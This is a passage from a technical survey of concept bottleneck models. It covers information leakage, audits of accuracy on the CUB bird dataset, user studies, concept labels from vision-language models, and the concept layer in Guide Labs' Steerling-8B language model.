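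On a set of celebrity photographs with 256 classes and only six concepts, this model was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network without concepts. Correcting its predicted concepts also improved its accuracy, but corrections barely helped an alternative design that adds unnamed units alongside ordinary concept scores.

The vectors make leakage easy because they depend on the image as well as the concept. A duck and a gull can both have p = 1 for webbed feet but different yes vectors, and a person who sees only p cannot see that difference. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes leakage of task information as part of the design. This leakage may also explain why concept embedding models tolerate a few wrong corrections better than ordinary bottlenecks do. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the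 vector for the wrong answer still carries useful information about the class.

### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

In October 2026, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested how much of the models' accuracy on this benchmark the concepts can explain. They first compared the class-level labels with the original labels, which came from one online worker per photograph. The two sets agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain about raised agreement to about 84%, so workers' uncertainty was not the main cause of the disagreement.

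Some disagreements arise because a photograph doesn't show the part in question. Others arise because males and females of a species have different plumage, and the vote gives the less common sex the wrong labels. The workers also made mistakes, such as labelling the tail in a photograph that showed only a head. In nearly two thirds of disagreements, the worker marked a concept as present and the class-level label marked it as absent.

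A model that reported exactly what the workers saw in each photograph would score about 82% on class-level concept labels, but Koh and colleagues' models scored about 97%. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score far above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species, including things that the photograph doesn't show.

They then trained classifiers to predict the species from the workers' labels for each photograph, without the image. The best was 37.5% accurate. Concept bottleneck and concept embedding models trained on class-level labels reached 72.6% and 76.9%. This gap is large enough to need an explanation, even though 37.5% is not a strict limit. The labels contain errors, and an image model can detect degrees of a property that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

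Part of the concept embedding model's accuracy comes from information that bypasses the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the species from each model's concept scores. For the concept embedding model, the classifier was 7.2 points less accurate than the model itself with class-level labels and 15.3 points less accurate with per-image labels. For the ordinary bottleneck, the gaps were only 3.6 and 1.0 points. A classifier that used the concept embedding model's internal vectors recovered nearly all of its accuracy.

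With class-level labels, rounding the ordinary bottleneck's scores lowered the accuracy recoverable from them by only 0.6 points, from 69.0% to 68.5%. With per-image labels, rounding lowered this accuracy by 5.1 points. This difference is expected if the class-level labels act as a code for the species.

Most of the remaining information came from outside the part that a concept describes. In another experiment, each concept score came from a small patch of the photograph instead of the whole image.

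| What each score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy recoverable from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores contained about as much information about the species as the workers' labels did. Adding the label loss raised the recoverable accuracy from 43% to 55% but reduced concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The patch-based networks also differ from the full-image one in architecture, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Very small patches also miss shapes and patterns that are legitimate evidence for a concept.

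Even a local score can be based on the wrong part of the image. In the 33-pixel model with class-level labels, 80% of the tested head concepts responded most strongly near the head, but only 18% of body concepts responded most strongly near the body. The model often used the head, which is distinctive for each species, to predict the colour of the body, wings or tail. With per-image labels, the share rose to 46% for body concepts and fell to 59% for head concepts.

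Saralajew and colleagues tested the concept embedding model by blurring the part of the bird that a concept described. This lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, about 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and a person watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

They did not test interventions directly. But if the score for "curved beak" really depends on the rest of the bird, a person who corrects it after looking at the beak is changing something other than what its name suggests. Better data would help, but very few real datasets have concept labels, as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters*. They generate artificial datasets in which researchers can control the concepts and the quality of the labels.

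### When some leakage is useful

Despite these results, a model may need information beyond its listed concepts. If the list for classifying animals leaves out "scales", a model without leakage will struggle to recognise reptiles. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that most real lists are incomplete in this way, and that people will not use a model that gives up much accuracy for a clean explanation.

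He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information must cover what the label needs and the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in the part of the model that an intervention changes. The first condition lets the model be accurate, and the second lets a person correct it. To encourage both, he adds a loss that measures errors in the answer after the true concept values have replaced the predicted ones:

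extra loss = label loss with every concept set to its true value

The head then has a reason to use the corrected values, and the other units have a reason to supply only what is missing.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with 22 concepts. A model with 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 concept scores, trained with the extra loss, identified the correct species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the unnamed units. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting concepts helped the model with unnamed units more. Without the extra loss, large models of this type did not respond properly to corrections.

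He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two copies of the non-leaky model trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in a similar way. The gain of 26 points suggests that the 500 unnamed units together also contribute a lot, which this comparison does not measure.

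Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model can fully explain its answers with an incomplete list of concepts. The second point seems wrong for a hard bottleneck with independent training, because its answer follows entirely from the listed values, even if it is often incorrect. Researchers must choose between explaining a weaker model fully and explaining only part of what a stronger model does. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be benign, but want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. The extra loss does not address that problem if the concept scores depend on the wrong part of the image.

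### Do concepts help people decide?

The simulated interventions assume an expert who always knows the right value. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, instead ran two studies with people recruited online. In one, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 participants told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Both models used six concepts with hard values, and the researchers trained the concept predictor and the linear head independently.

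Each participant worked under one of four conditions and classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

| Condition | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that the participant can edit | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant difference between them overall. But the concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. For sparrows, both conditions with concepts were significantly better than no support, while the answer alone was not. The three kinds of support again did not differ significantly from each other. The model alone would have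 scored 80% on these items, only slightly worse than people working with it.

Participants changed wrong concept values more often than correct ones (33% against 5% for sparrows, and 22% against 9% for emails). Editing was associated with better answers only for sparrows, where accuracy was 88% on items that participants edited and 79% on the others. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy with editable concepts to 86% for sparrows, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. This may be because people who choose to edit are more careful, rather than because editing helps, though the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

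Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, can easily check the concepts, and actually edit them. The two tasks differed in both difficulty and how clear the concepts were, so it isn't possible to tell from these studies how much each matters. One possible drawback is that, in both studies, participants who edited concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the model could beat a human novice. That may be reasonable, since they had seen the model's mistakes.

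The sparrow study also avoided the main flaws in CUB's labels, because the researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. A person using an ordinary CUB model would see 112 concepts instead of six, and would sometimes see "striped chest: yes" for a bird photographed from behind, with no way to check it.

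## Concept labels supplied by other models

Concept labels are rare because somebody has to decide whether each concept applies to each training image. For CUB's 112 concepts, a training set of 4,800 photographs requires over half a million decisions. Since 2022, many researchers have used pretrained models for this work. A language model generates the concepts, and a vision-language model, which relates images to text, scores how well each concept fits each image. The rest of the bottleneck stays the same, with a layer of named scores followed by a linear head. Researchers can now build a concept bottleneck for almost any collection of images, but the concept names are only as reliable as the labels from the pretrained models.

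### Asking a language model for the list

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-3 three questions about each class: which features matter most for recognising it, what people commonly see around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. For "duck", the answers might include "webbed feet", "a lake" and "bird". Asking about surroundings can lead the trained network to rely on shortcuts such as the lake. For CUB, the researchers used only the question about features. A program then deleted long phrases, near-copies of class names or of other concepts, and concepts that did not match any training images well.

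Strange entries can survive such filters. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, list examples from the bird vocabularies of earlier methods, including "a Mohs hardness of 10" (a property of diamonds) and "loud, rasping voice". A photograph shows neither, but the head can still use these units like any others. An explanation may therefore attribute a prediction to a sound.

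### From a list to a score for each image

CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, converts images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. It was trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings, so the similarity between the embeddings of a photograph and the phrase "webbed feet" can serve as a score for that concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues computed this similarity for every training image and every concept. They then added a linear layer to an existing network and trained each unit to follow one concept's similarities. Let q be the unit's outputs over the training images and p the CLIP similarities, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

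cosine similarity of q³ and p³

where the cube applies to each number separately. It turns 2 into 8 but leaves 1 unchanged, so the images that match a concept strongly count most. The researchers dropped any concept whose unit scored below 0.45 on validation images. The finished model no longer needs CLIP. It was 72.0% accurate on ImageNet with 4,505 concepts, compared with 76.1% for the original network, and 74.3% accurate on CUB, compared with 76.7%.

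*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) represents each concept as a direction among the features of a trained network. If people supply example images, one way to find the direction, described in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), is to subtract the average features of images without the concept from those of images with it. For example, if the averages are (3, 1) with stripes and (1, 1) without, the difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when rescaled to length 1. Without example images, the direction can be CLIP's embedding of the word "stripes", but then the network must be CLIP's own image encoder. When the concepts leave out too much, one variant recovers accuracy by adding a second predictor that uses the network's features directly, so part of the answer bypasses the concepts.

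*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) takes yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase and gives each box a confidence score. A concept counts as present if it has a box above a confidence threshold. The method also makes extra training images by cropping a photograph to one box and training the layer to predict only that box's concept. This discourages the layer from predicting webbed feet because the photograph shows a lake. The detector should also filter out concepts that can't be seen, but Debole and colleagues still found "a loud caw" on the method's list for birds.

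CLIP's similarity scores can be poor concept labels even when they support good predictions. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that a bottleneck built on these scores had 75.84% accuracy on CUB species but only 24.43% on concepts. On a dataset with 18 easy concepts, accuracy was 95.63% for classes and 58.85% for concepts.

### Why accuracy says little about the concepts

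A bottleneck can classify well even if its concepts are meaningless. Suppose a network describes each image with two features, z₁ and z₂, and the two "concepts" are arbitrary mixtures of them:

c₁ = z₁ + z₂

c₂ = z₁ − z₂

The head can recover z₁ as (c₁ + c₂)/2 and z₂ as (c₁ − c₂)/2, so it can do everything a linear classifier could do with the original features, whatever the mixtures are called. Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version for k random mixtures of d features. Their upper bound on the head's expected squared error, relative to a classifier that uses the features directly, is proportional to 1 − k/d and reaches zero when k = d. The label-free ImageNet model has more than twice as many concepts as its network has features, so only a restriction on the head can make the concepts a real bottleneck.

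One such restriction limits the number of concepts behind each prediction. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) count how many concepts are needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. When they limited this number to an average of five, the label-free method's accuracy on CUB was 58.08%.

This limit does not help if the labels reveal the class. To save work, Srivastava and colleagues ran the detector only for concepts on the list for the image's own class. If "webbed feet" is on the duck's list but not the gull's, every gull gets the label "no" without being checked, so the unit learns to recognise ducks. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, and this bottleneck still came close to the original network's accuracy on CUB with only one or two concepts per prediction. When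 they ran the detector for every concept on every image, accuracy fell, and real concepts did slightly better than random words as long as each prediction used few of them.

Two other designs from 2026 restrict the information the classifier can use. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own small set of concepts, which keeps vehicle concepts such as "doors" from helping to identify a cat. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, use captions instead of a concept list. A vision-language model describes each image, a program deletes class names from the captions, and a text classifier predicts the class from the remaining text. They call this design leakage-free by construction, since the classifier never receives the image and training it cannot change the captions. But a vision-language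 model that recognises a species could still describe typical features that the photograph doesn't show, and deleting the species name would not prevent this.

### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls methods that start from a list of concepts "top-down" and methods that derive concepts from the images "bottom-up". De Santis and colleagues argue for bottom-up methods because a list written in advance may contain concepts that do not help with the task or that the network cannot learn from the data. They also argue that people can learn from a network's own concepts, as chess grandmasters did from concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero.

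De Santis and colleagues' method, M-CBM, trains a sparse autoencoder on the features of an ordinary classifier. GPT-4.1 names each feature the autoencoder finds after seeing ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Because they treat this name as a hypothesis, they have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as "present" or "absent" in about 1,000 images. They then train a new concept layer on those labels and use it as the bottleneck in place of the autoencoder's features. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet's 2,648 concepts.

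The table compares accuracy when an average of five concepts covers 95% of the contributions.

| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM, asked about every concept in every image | 69.12% | 64.55% | Too expensive to run |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |

M-CBM loses 3 to 7 points, far less than the label-free method. But its advantage over random words on CUB disappears once predictions use ten or more concepts. The names can also be wrong. Some concepts for moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting around the mole.

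Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, try to keep only the features that a task needs. They start with a sparse autoencoder trained on general data and a "teacher", an ordinary classifier that uses the same image features. Their algorithm adds one autoencoder feature at a time to the bottleneck. In each round it finds the images on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, and the regions that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. Features that are active in those regions become candidates. If c lists a candidate's activity over all images and R lists the remaining errors, its score for a single output is

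|c · R| / ‖c‖

Suppose the bottleneck's "waterbird" score is 2 too low for two ducks and 2 too high for two finches, so that R = (2, 2, −2, −2). A feature active only on the ducks, (1, 1, 0, 0), scores 2.8. A feature equally active on all four images scores 0, because it cannot account for any difference between them. The algorithm adds the highest-scoring feature, retrains the bottleneck and repeats.

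A final round of training uses only the first few selected features, varying the number at random. The finished model can then stop after a few concepts on easy images and use more on hard ones. Across six image and two text datasets, Stammer and colleagues matched or exceeded the teacher's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as earlier annotation-free methods used. The features are named last, when only a few dozen remain. With so few, an automated system can test each name by editing images, for example to find out whether a feature follows colour or shape, and a person can check the results.

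Bottom-up methods don't let users choose the concepts. A radiologist who grades arthritis by bone spurs cannot require the model to have a unit for them, and without one there is nothing to inspect or correct. Researchers also can't compare the discovered concepts with existing expert labels, because those labels describe other concepts. If the original classifier recognises waterbirds by the lake in the background, these methods should find the lake as a concept. This can reveal the shortcut, but a bottleneck that copies the classifier will use it too.

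### How closely borrowed labels match expert ones

Debole and colleagues tested concept labels from other models on three datasets that already had expert labels. Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts for colours, shapes and sizes, and the task is to detect a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict gender from 39 other attributes. The third dataset was CUB. Every method used the dataset's own concept names, so the results don't depend on how well a language model lists concepts.

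The table shows precision, the share of a model's "yes" labels that the experts confirm, followed by recall, the share of the experts' "yes" labels that the model finds. A small trained classifier for each concept turned CLIP's output into yes-or-no labels. LLaVA is a vision-language model that answers questions about images.

| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
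| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

Grounding DINO scores very well on CUB, but the score may not measure how well it detects what is visible in the photographs. The reference labels are class-level, so they include features that a given photograph doesn't show. LLaVA's prompt named the species, so it could answer from general knowledge. If Grounding DINO was asked only about concepts on each species' own list, as in the original VLG-CBM, its precision would be high almost regardless of what it detected.

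Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks on the different labels. In each cell below, the first number is the F1 score for the final answer and the second measures how well the concept scores match the expert labels. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Bottleneck | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.91 |
| Label-free (CLIP similarities) | 0.96, 0.31 | 0.99, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.25 |
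| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.52, 0.24 | 0.98, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.79 |
| LLaVA's labels | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.95, 0.51 | 0.66, 0.43 |

The label-free model's task accuracy is nearly as high as the expert-labelled model's on CUB and Shapes3d, and higher on CelebA, but its concepts are much worse on all three datasets. On CUB, VLG-CBM has far better concepts than the label-free model but lower task accuracy. Task accuracy is therefore a poor guide to concept quality.

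The size of the gaps is less certain. The paper describes the concept score as the area under the ROC curve, on which random guessing scores about 0.5, but many of the reported values are well below that. A later paper by several of the same researchers reports higher values for the same methods, including 0.72 instead of 0.31 for the label-free model on Shapes3d. Both papers rank expert labels first on every dataset.

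Concept labels from other models led to more leakage than expert labels on CelebA, but less on CUB. Debole and colleagues measured leakage by checking whether the learned concepts that should be least relevant predict the answer better than their true values do. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on CelebA was 0.41 with expert labels, 0.53 for the label-free model and 0.92 for VLG-CBM. On CUB, it was 0.10 with expert labels and at most 0.02 for the others.

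### Spreading a few expert labels

In *Concepts Worth Having* (May 2026), Debole, Passerini and colleagues proposed a compromise called VH-CBM. An expert labels a few hundred images, and the method extends those labels to the rest according to how close the images are in a pretrained model's embedding space. It doesn't need to match images to concept names, so it also works with DINO, a vision model trained without text.

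The method extends the labels with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value from nearby known values and also estimates its own uncertainty. Closeness between two images falls with the distance between their embeddings:

closeness = exp(−distance² / 2ρ²)

Training adjusts ρ, which sets how far a label's influence reaches. In a simplified example, 2ρ² = 4, the expert has marked webbed feet as present (1) in one photograph, and the default for other photographs is 0. A photograph at distance 1 from the labelled one has a closeness of 0.78, so its predicted value is 0.78 and its uncertainty (the variance) falls from 1 to 0.39. At distance 4, the prediction is only 0.02 and the uncertainty stays near 1. With more labelled photographs, the process combines their influence.

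The expert first labels every concept in 40 images. In each of five further rounds, the program selects the concepts with the least certain predictions for the expert to label, up to the number of labels needed for 60 full images. The total effort equals fully labelling 340 images. A linear head then learns to predict the task labels from the predicted concepts, using the whole training set.

The table gives F1 scores for the concepts. The column without expert labels shows the best of three methods that rely on a vision-language model. The VH-CBM results use CLIP's embeddings.

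| Dataset | Share labelled | No expert labels | VH-CBM | Ordinary bottleneck, same share | Ordinary bottleneck, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

With about 1% of the labels, VH-CBM closes roughly four fifths of the gap between no labels and full labels on Shapes3d, and just over half on CelebA. It slightly outperforms the fully labelled bottleneck on skin lesions, but the two use different image networks, so this does not show that fewer labels are better.

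A plain linear classifier trained on DINO's embeddings with the same number of labels did about as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and skin lesions, so the process is probably not responsible for most of the gain. It has a clearer advantage in calibration, meaning that concepts it rates as 80% likely are present about 80% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the fully labelled bottlenecks, so a person deciding which concept scores to check can rely more on its confidence.

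### When a borrowed label is good enough

Debole and colleagues (2025) suggest that a vision-language model supplies better concept labels when it was trained on similar concepts, such as hair colours and eyeglasses, and when the images resemble its training images. Colours and shapes are familiar concepts, so they attribute the poor results on Shapes3d to its artificial scenes.

The VH-CBM results point to a different problem, that of connecting concepts to their names. CLIP's embeddings of the same scenes gave good concept scores once an expert had labelled a few hundred images, and therefore already separated most of the concepts. Some names are ambiguous even to people. Shapes3d has eight object sizes, from "miniscule" to "enormous", and a single image cannot show where "slightly big" ends and "big" begins. CelebA includes "attractive" and "big nose", on which two people may reasonably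 disagree. For concepts like these, a few labelled examples both define the concept and teach it to the model.

In specialist fields, concept labels from other models can be useless. For the seven lesion types that serve as concepts in the skin-lesion dataset, VLG-CBM's area under the ROC curve was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the label-free method's was 0.56. VH-CBM reached 0.88 with expert labels for 4.8% of the images. GPT-4.1 may do better than the older detectors, but De Santis and colleagues had no expert labels for their skin-lesion concepts to check it against. Wang and Paschke recommend manual review in specialist fields, where a general vision-language model may lack coverage.

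The labelling models in the 2025 comparison were small enough to run on whole datasets with little compute, so stronger models may do better. Anyone considering a newer model can test it by comparing its labels with an expert's on a few hundred images, asking each question without revealing the image's class. If the model fails, they can use the expert's labels to train a hybrid.

The accuracy the labels need also depends on how people will use the concepts. On Shapes3d, the label-free bottleneck detected the red pill almost as well as the expert-labelled bottleneck did, which may be enough for someone who only wants the prediction. But someone who corrects the label-free bottleneck's score for "red object" may be changing a unit that has little to do with red.

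## Language models with a built-in concept layer

A concept bottleneck can classify text much as it classifies images, for example by scoring a restaurant review for concepts such as "overpriced". A model that writes text is harder to build this way, because choosing the next word may require almost any concept.

### Short concept lists

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, first built bottlenecks for four text classification datasets. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class and got between 208 and 476 per dataset. Asking a language model whether each concept applies to each text would have taken about 267 million queries on one dataset, so they scored each concept by how similar its embedding was to the text's. They then set a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT had listed it for a class other than the text's. This correction raised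 accuracy on film reviews from 90.1% to 94.1%, close to the 94.6% of an ordinary model.

Like VLG-CBM's bird labels, the corrected scores reveal the class. For example, a negative review that praises the food gets a zero for "amazing flavors", because that concept belongs to the positive class. Even so, at least one unit matched its name fairly well. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit, the predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as describing something as overpriced.

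For models that write text, one study used the datasets' own labels as concepts, such as "sport" and "business" for news, and added unnamed units to carry everything else. The model relied too much on the unnamed units, so on a dataset of encyclopedia topics, turning up the unit for a topic produced text on that topic only 21% of the time. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to detect the topic from the unnamed units, while training those units so that the classifier would give every topic equal probability. This raised the success rate to 76%, but a handful of topic units still explains very little about why the model chose a particular word.

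### Splitting a word's score into concepts

Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for a model trained on web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. They built a library of 33,732 concepts for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that their company, Guide Labs, released in February 2026. All results below on Steerling-8B and its concept library come from Guide Labs, while the benchmark scores of competing models come from other developers' reports and evaluations.

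Steerling is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Its 32 layers turn the text into a hidden state h at each position, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary transformer, a linear output layer multiplies h by a list of weights W for each word in the vocabulary to get that word's score. Steerling has a concept layer in between, which splits h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

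Each concept has an embedding of the same length as h and an activation between 0 and 1, and it contributes the product of the two to h. The training data has labels for the known concepts but not for the 101,196 unknown ones, which the model learns by itself. The residual is the part of h that the concepts don't account for. Because the output layer is linear, each word's score is also a sum of contributions from the concepts and the residual.

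In a toy version, h = (3, 2) and the output weights for the word "goal" are (2, 1), so the word's score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8.

| Part | Activation × embedding | Result | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "football" | 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| An unknown concept | 0.5 × (1, 3) | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 |
| Residual | | (0.7, 0.5) | 1.9 |
| Total | | (3, 2) | 8.0 |

In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position.

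The sum is exact by definition. If we rename "football" to "cooking", the table still adds up to 8. If we replace its embedding with random numbers, the residual makes up the difference. Anyone could split an ordinary language model's scores this way after training, using any list of directions. The split is informative only if the names are right and the residual is small.

The residual also affects interventions. Setting "football" to 0 lowers the score by 3.6 if the residual stays fixed. If the model recalculated the residual, the new residual would include the missing (1.8, 0) and the score would still be 8.

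An earlier version, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), passed only the known and unknown concepts to the output layer. Guide Labs later compared the two designs on models with about 1.5 billion weights. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, was about 36% with the residual and 31% without it, so Steerling-8B keeps the residual.

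### What each loss term does

Training minimises the sum of four losses with equal weights:

word loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss

The word loss is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words. The other three shape the concept layer.

The concept loss ties each known concept to its label. The labels apply to chunks of text, typically a few sentences long, and do not say which words express the concept. The model therefore combines its activations kₜ at the different positions t into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

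chunk probability = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93. If the concept is labeled as present, the loss is only 0.07, because one strong activation is enough to bring the result close to 1.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match what remains of h after subtracting the known concepts listed in the labels. This keeps the residual small, but it also trains the unknown concepts to copy whatever the known ones leave out, even if it is hard to name.

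The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that an unknown concept does not duplicate a known one such as "football". Correlation measures only linear relationships, so the two parts can still share information, as with concept whitening.

The word loss can also cause leakage in the known concepts. To limit this, training replaces the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. It does this every time at first, half the time later, and never by the end, because the finished model will have no labels. In a small experiment, Madsen and colleagues phased out the replacement early in training. The match between each concept's name and the words it promotes then stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they kept replacing the predictions half the time. Accuracy was the same in both cases,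 so measuring it would not have revealed the problem.

### Removing a word fairly

We can measure how much a word in the prompt matters by removing it and seeing how the output changes. But most language models are trained to predict the next word from complete text, so a blank in the middle falls outside their training data, just as a grey patch does for an image network trained only on complete images.

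Steerling is a diffusion language model. During training, a random share of the tokens is replaced with a mask symbol, and the model learns to predict the originals. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, starting from a fully masked block and filling it in step by step. Because the model learns to treat a mask as missing information, replacing a token with a mask is a fair test of what happens when that token is removed.

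However, Steerling's attributions use a less direct method, Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients over small steps from the mask's embedding to the word's embedding. The model was trained only on the two ends of this path, not on the blends of mask and word between them, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as consisting of states the model was trained on.

### How Guide Labs labelled a trillion tokens

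Guide Labs' labelling pipeline, Atlas, relies on other models. A program first divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an openly available language model, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, covering attributes such as topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

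The next stage turned the tags into concepts. An algorithm sorted them into 80,000 clusters by embedding similarity, so "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. Mistral rated the clusters for coherence, and the researchers discarded about 17,000. Mistral then named the rest, and the pipeline merged near-duplicates, leaving about 33,600 concepts. Another 126 labels for tone, demographic references and AI alignment brought the total to 33,732.

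Finally, Guide Labs trained a smaller network on 2.3 million of the labelled chunks and used it to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks and more than a trillion tokens. Steerling learned from this network's labels.

Mistral, which had written the tags and named the clusters, also judged the quality of the labels on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50. The smaller network's predictions, which Steerling learned from, averaged only 2.94, just below "moderately present". Human raters gave the tags and concepts scores about 0.4 points higher, but they checked only 50 chunks.

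### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest lift:

lift = frequency in chunks with the concept ÷ frequency in all chunks

A word that is 20 times as common in chunks labelled "football" as in the whole corpus has a lift of 20.

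Nine annotators, who saw only these words, named what the words had in common and rated how clearly the list formed a single concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of the responses, a borderline one in 27%, and an incoherent or noisy list in 17%. Eight annotators then rated different names for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where the names came from and did not score their own.

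| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Other annotators | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

Atlas therefore seems to name groups of words with a common meaning at least as well as people do. The second test covered only about 0.1% of the library, and the researchers say that the study does not certify individual concepts.

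The study also tests the labels rather than Steerling, because it compares names with words from labelled text, and the model may have learned something different from those labels. To test the model itself, Guide Labs listed the words whose scores each concept's embedding raises most and had Mistral rate how well they fit the concept's name. The final version averaged 3.81 out of 5, where 3 means many of the words are off-topic and 4 means most fit.

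Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model detects known concepts in new text with an AUC of 0.962, which shows that the activations follow the labels. The concept loss of 0.002 is weaker evidence. The labelling network assigns only about eight concepts to each chunk, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

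### What the concept layer costs

To measure the effect on capability, Guide Labs trained next-word and diffusion models with and without the concept layer, in sizes from 10 million to 5 billion weights. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer adds a small overhead that stays fixed as models grow. The word loss fell slightly faster with compute in models with the layer (for next-word models, in proportion to compute^−0.070 with the layer and compute^−0.060 without it). They attribute this to the layer handicapping small models, since the concept library is the same size in every model and the layer therefore makes up 89% of the smallest model's weights but only 4% of Steerling's.

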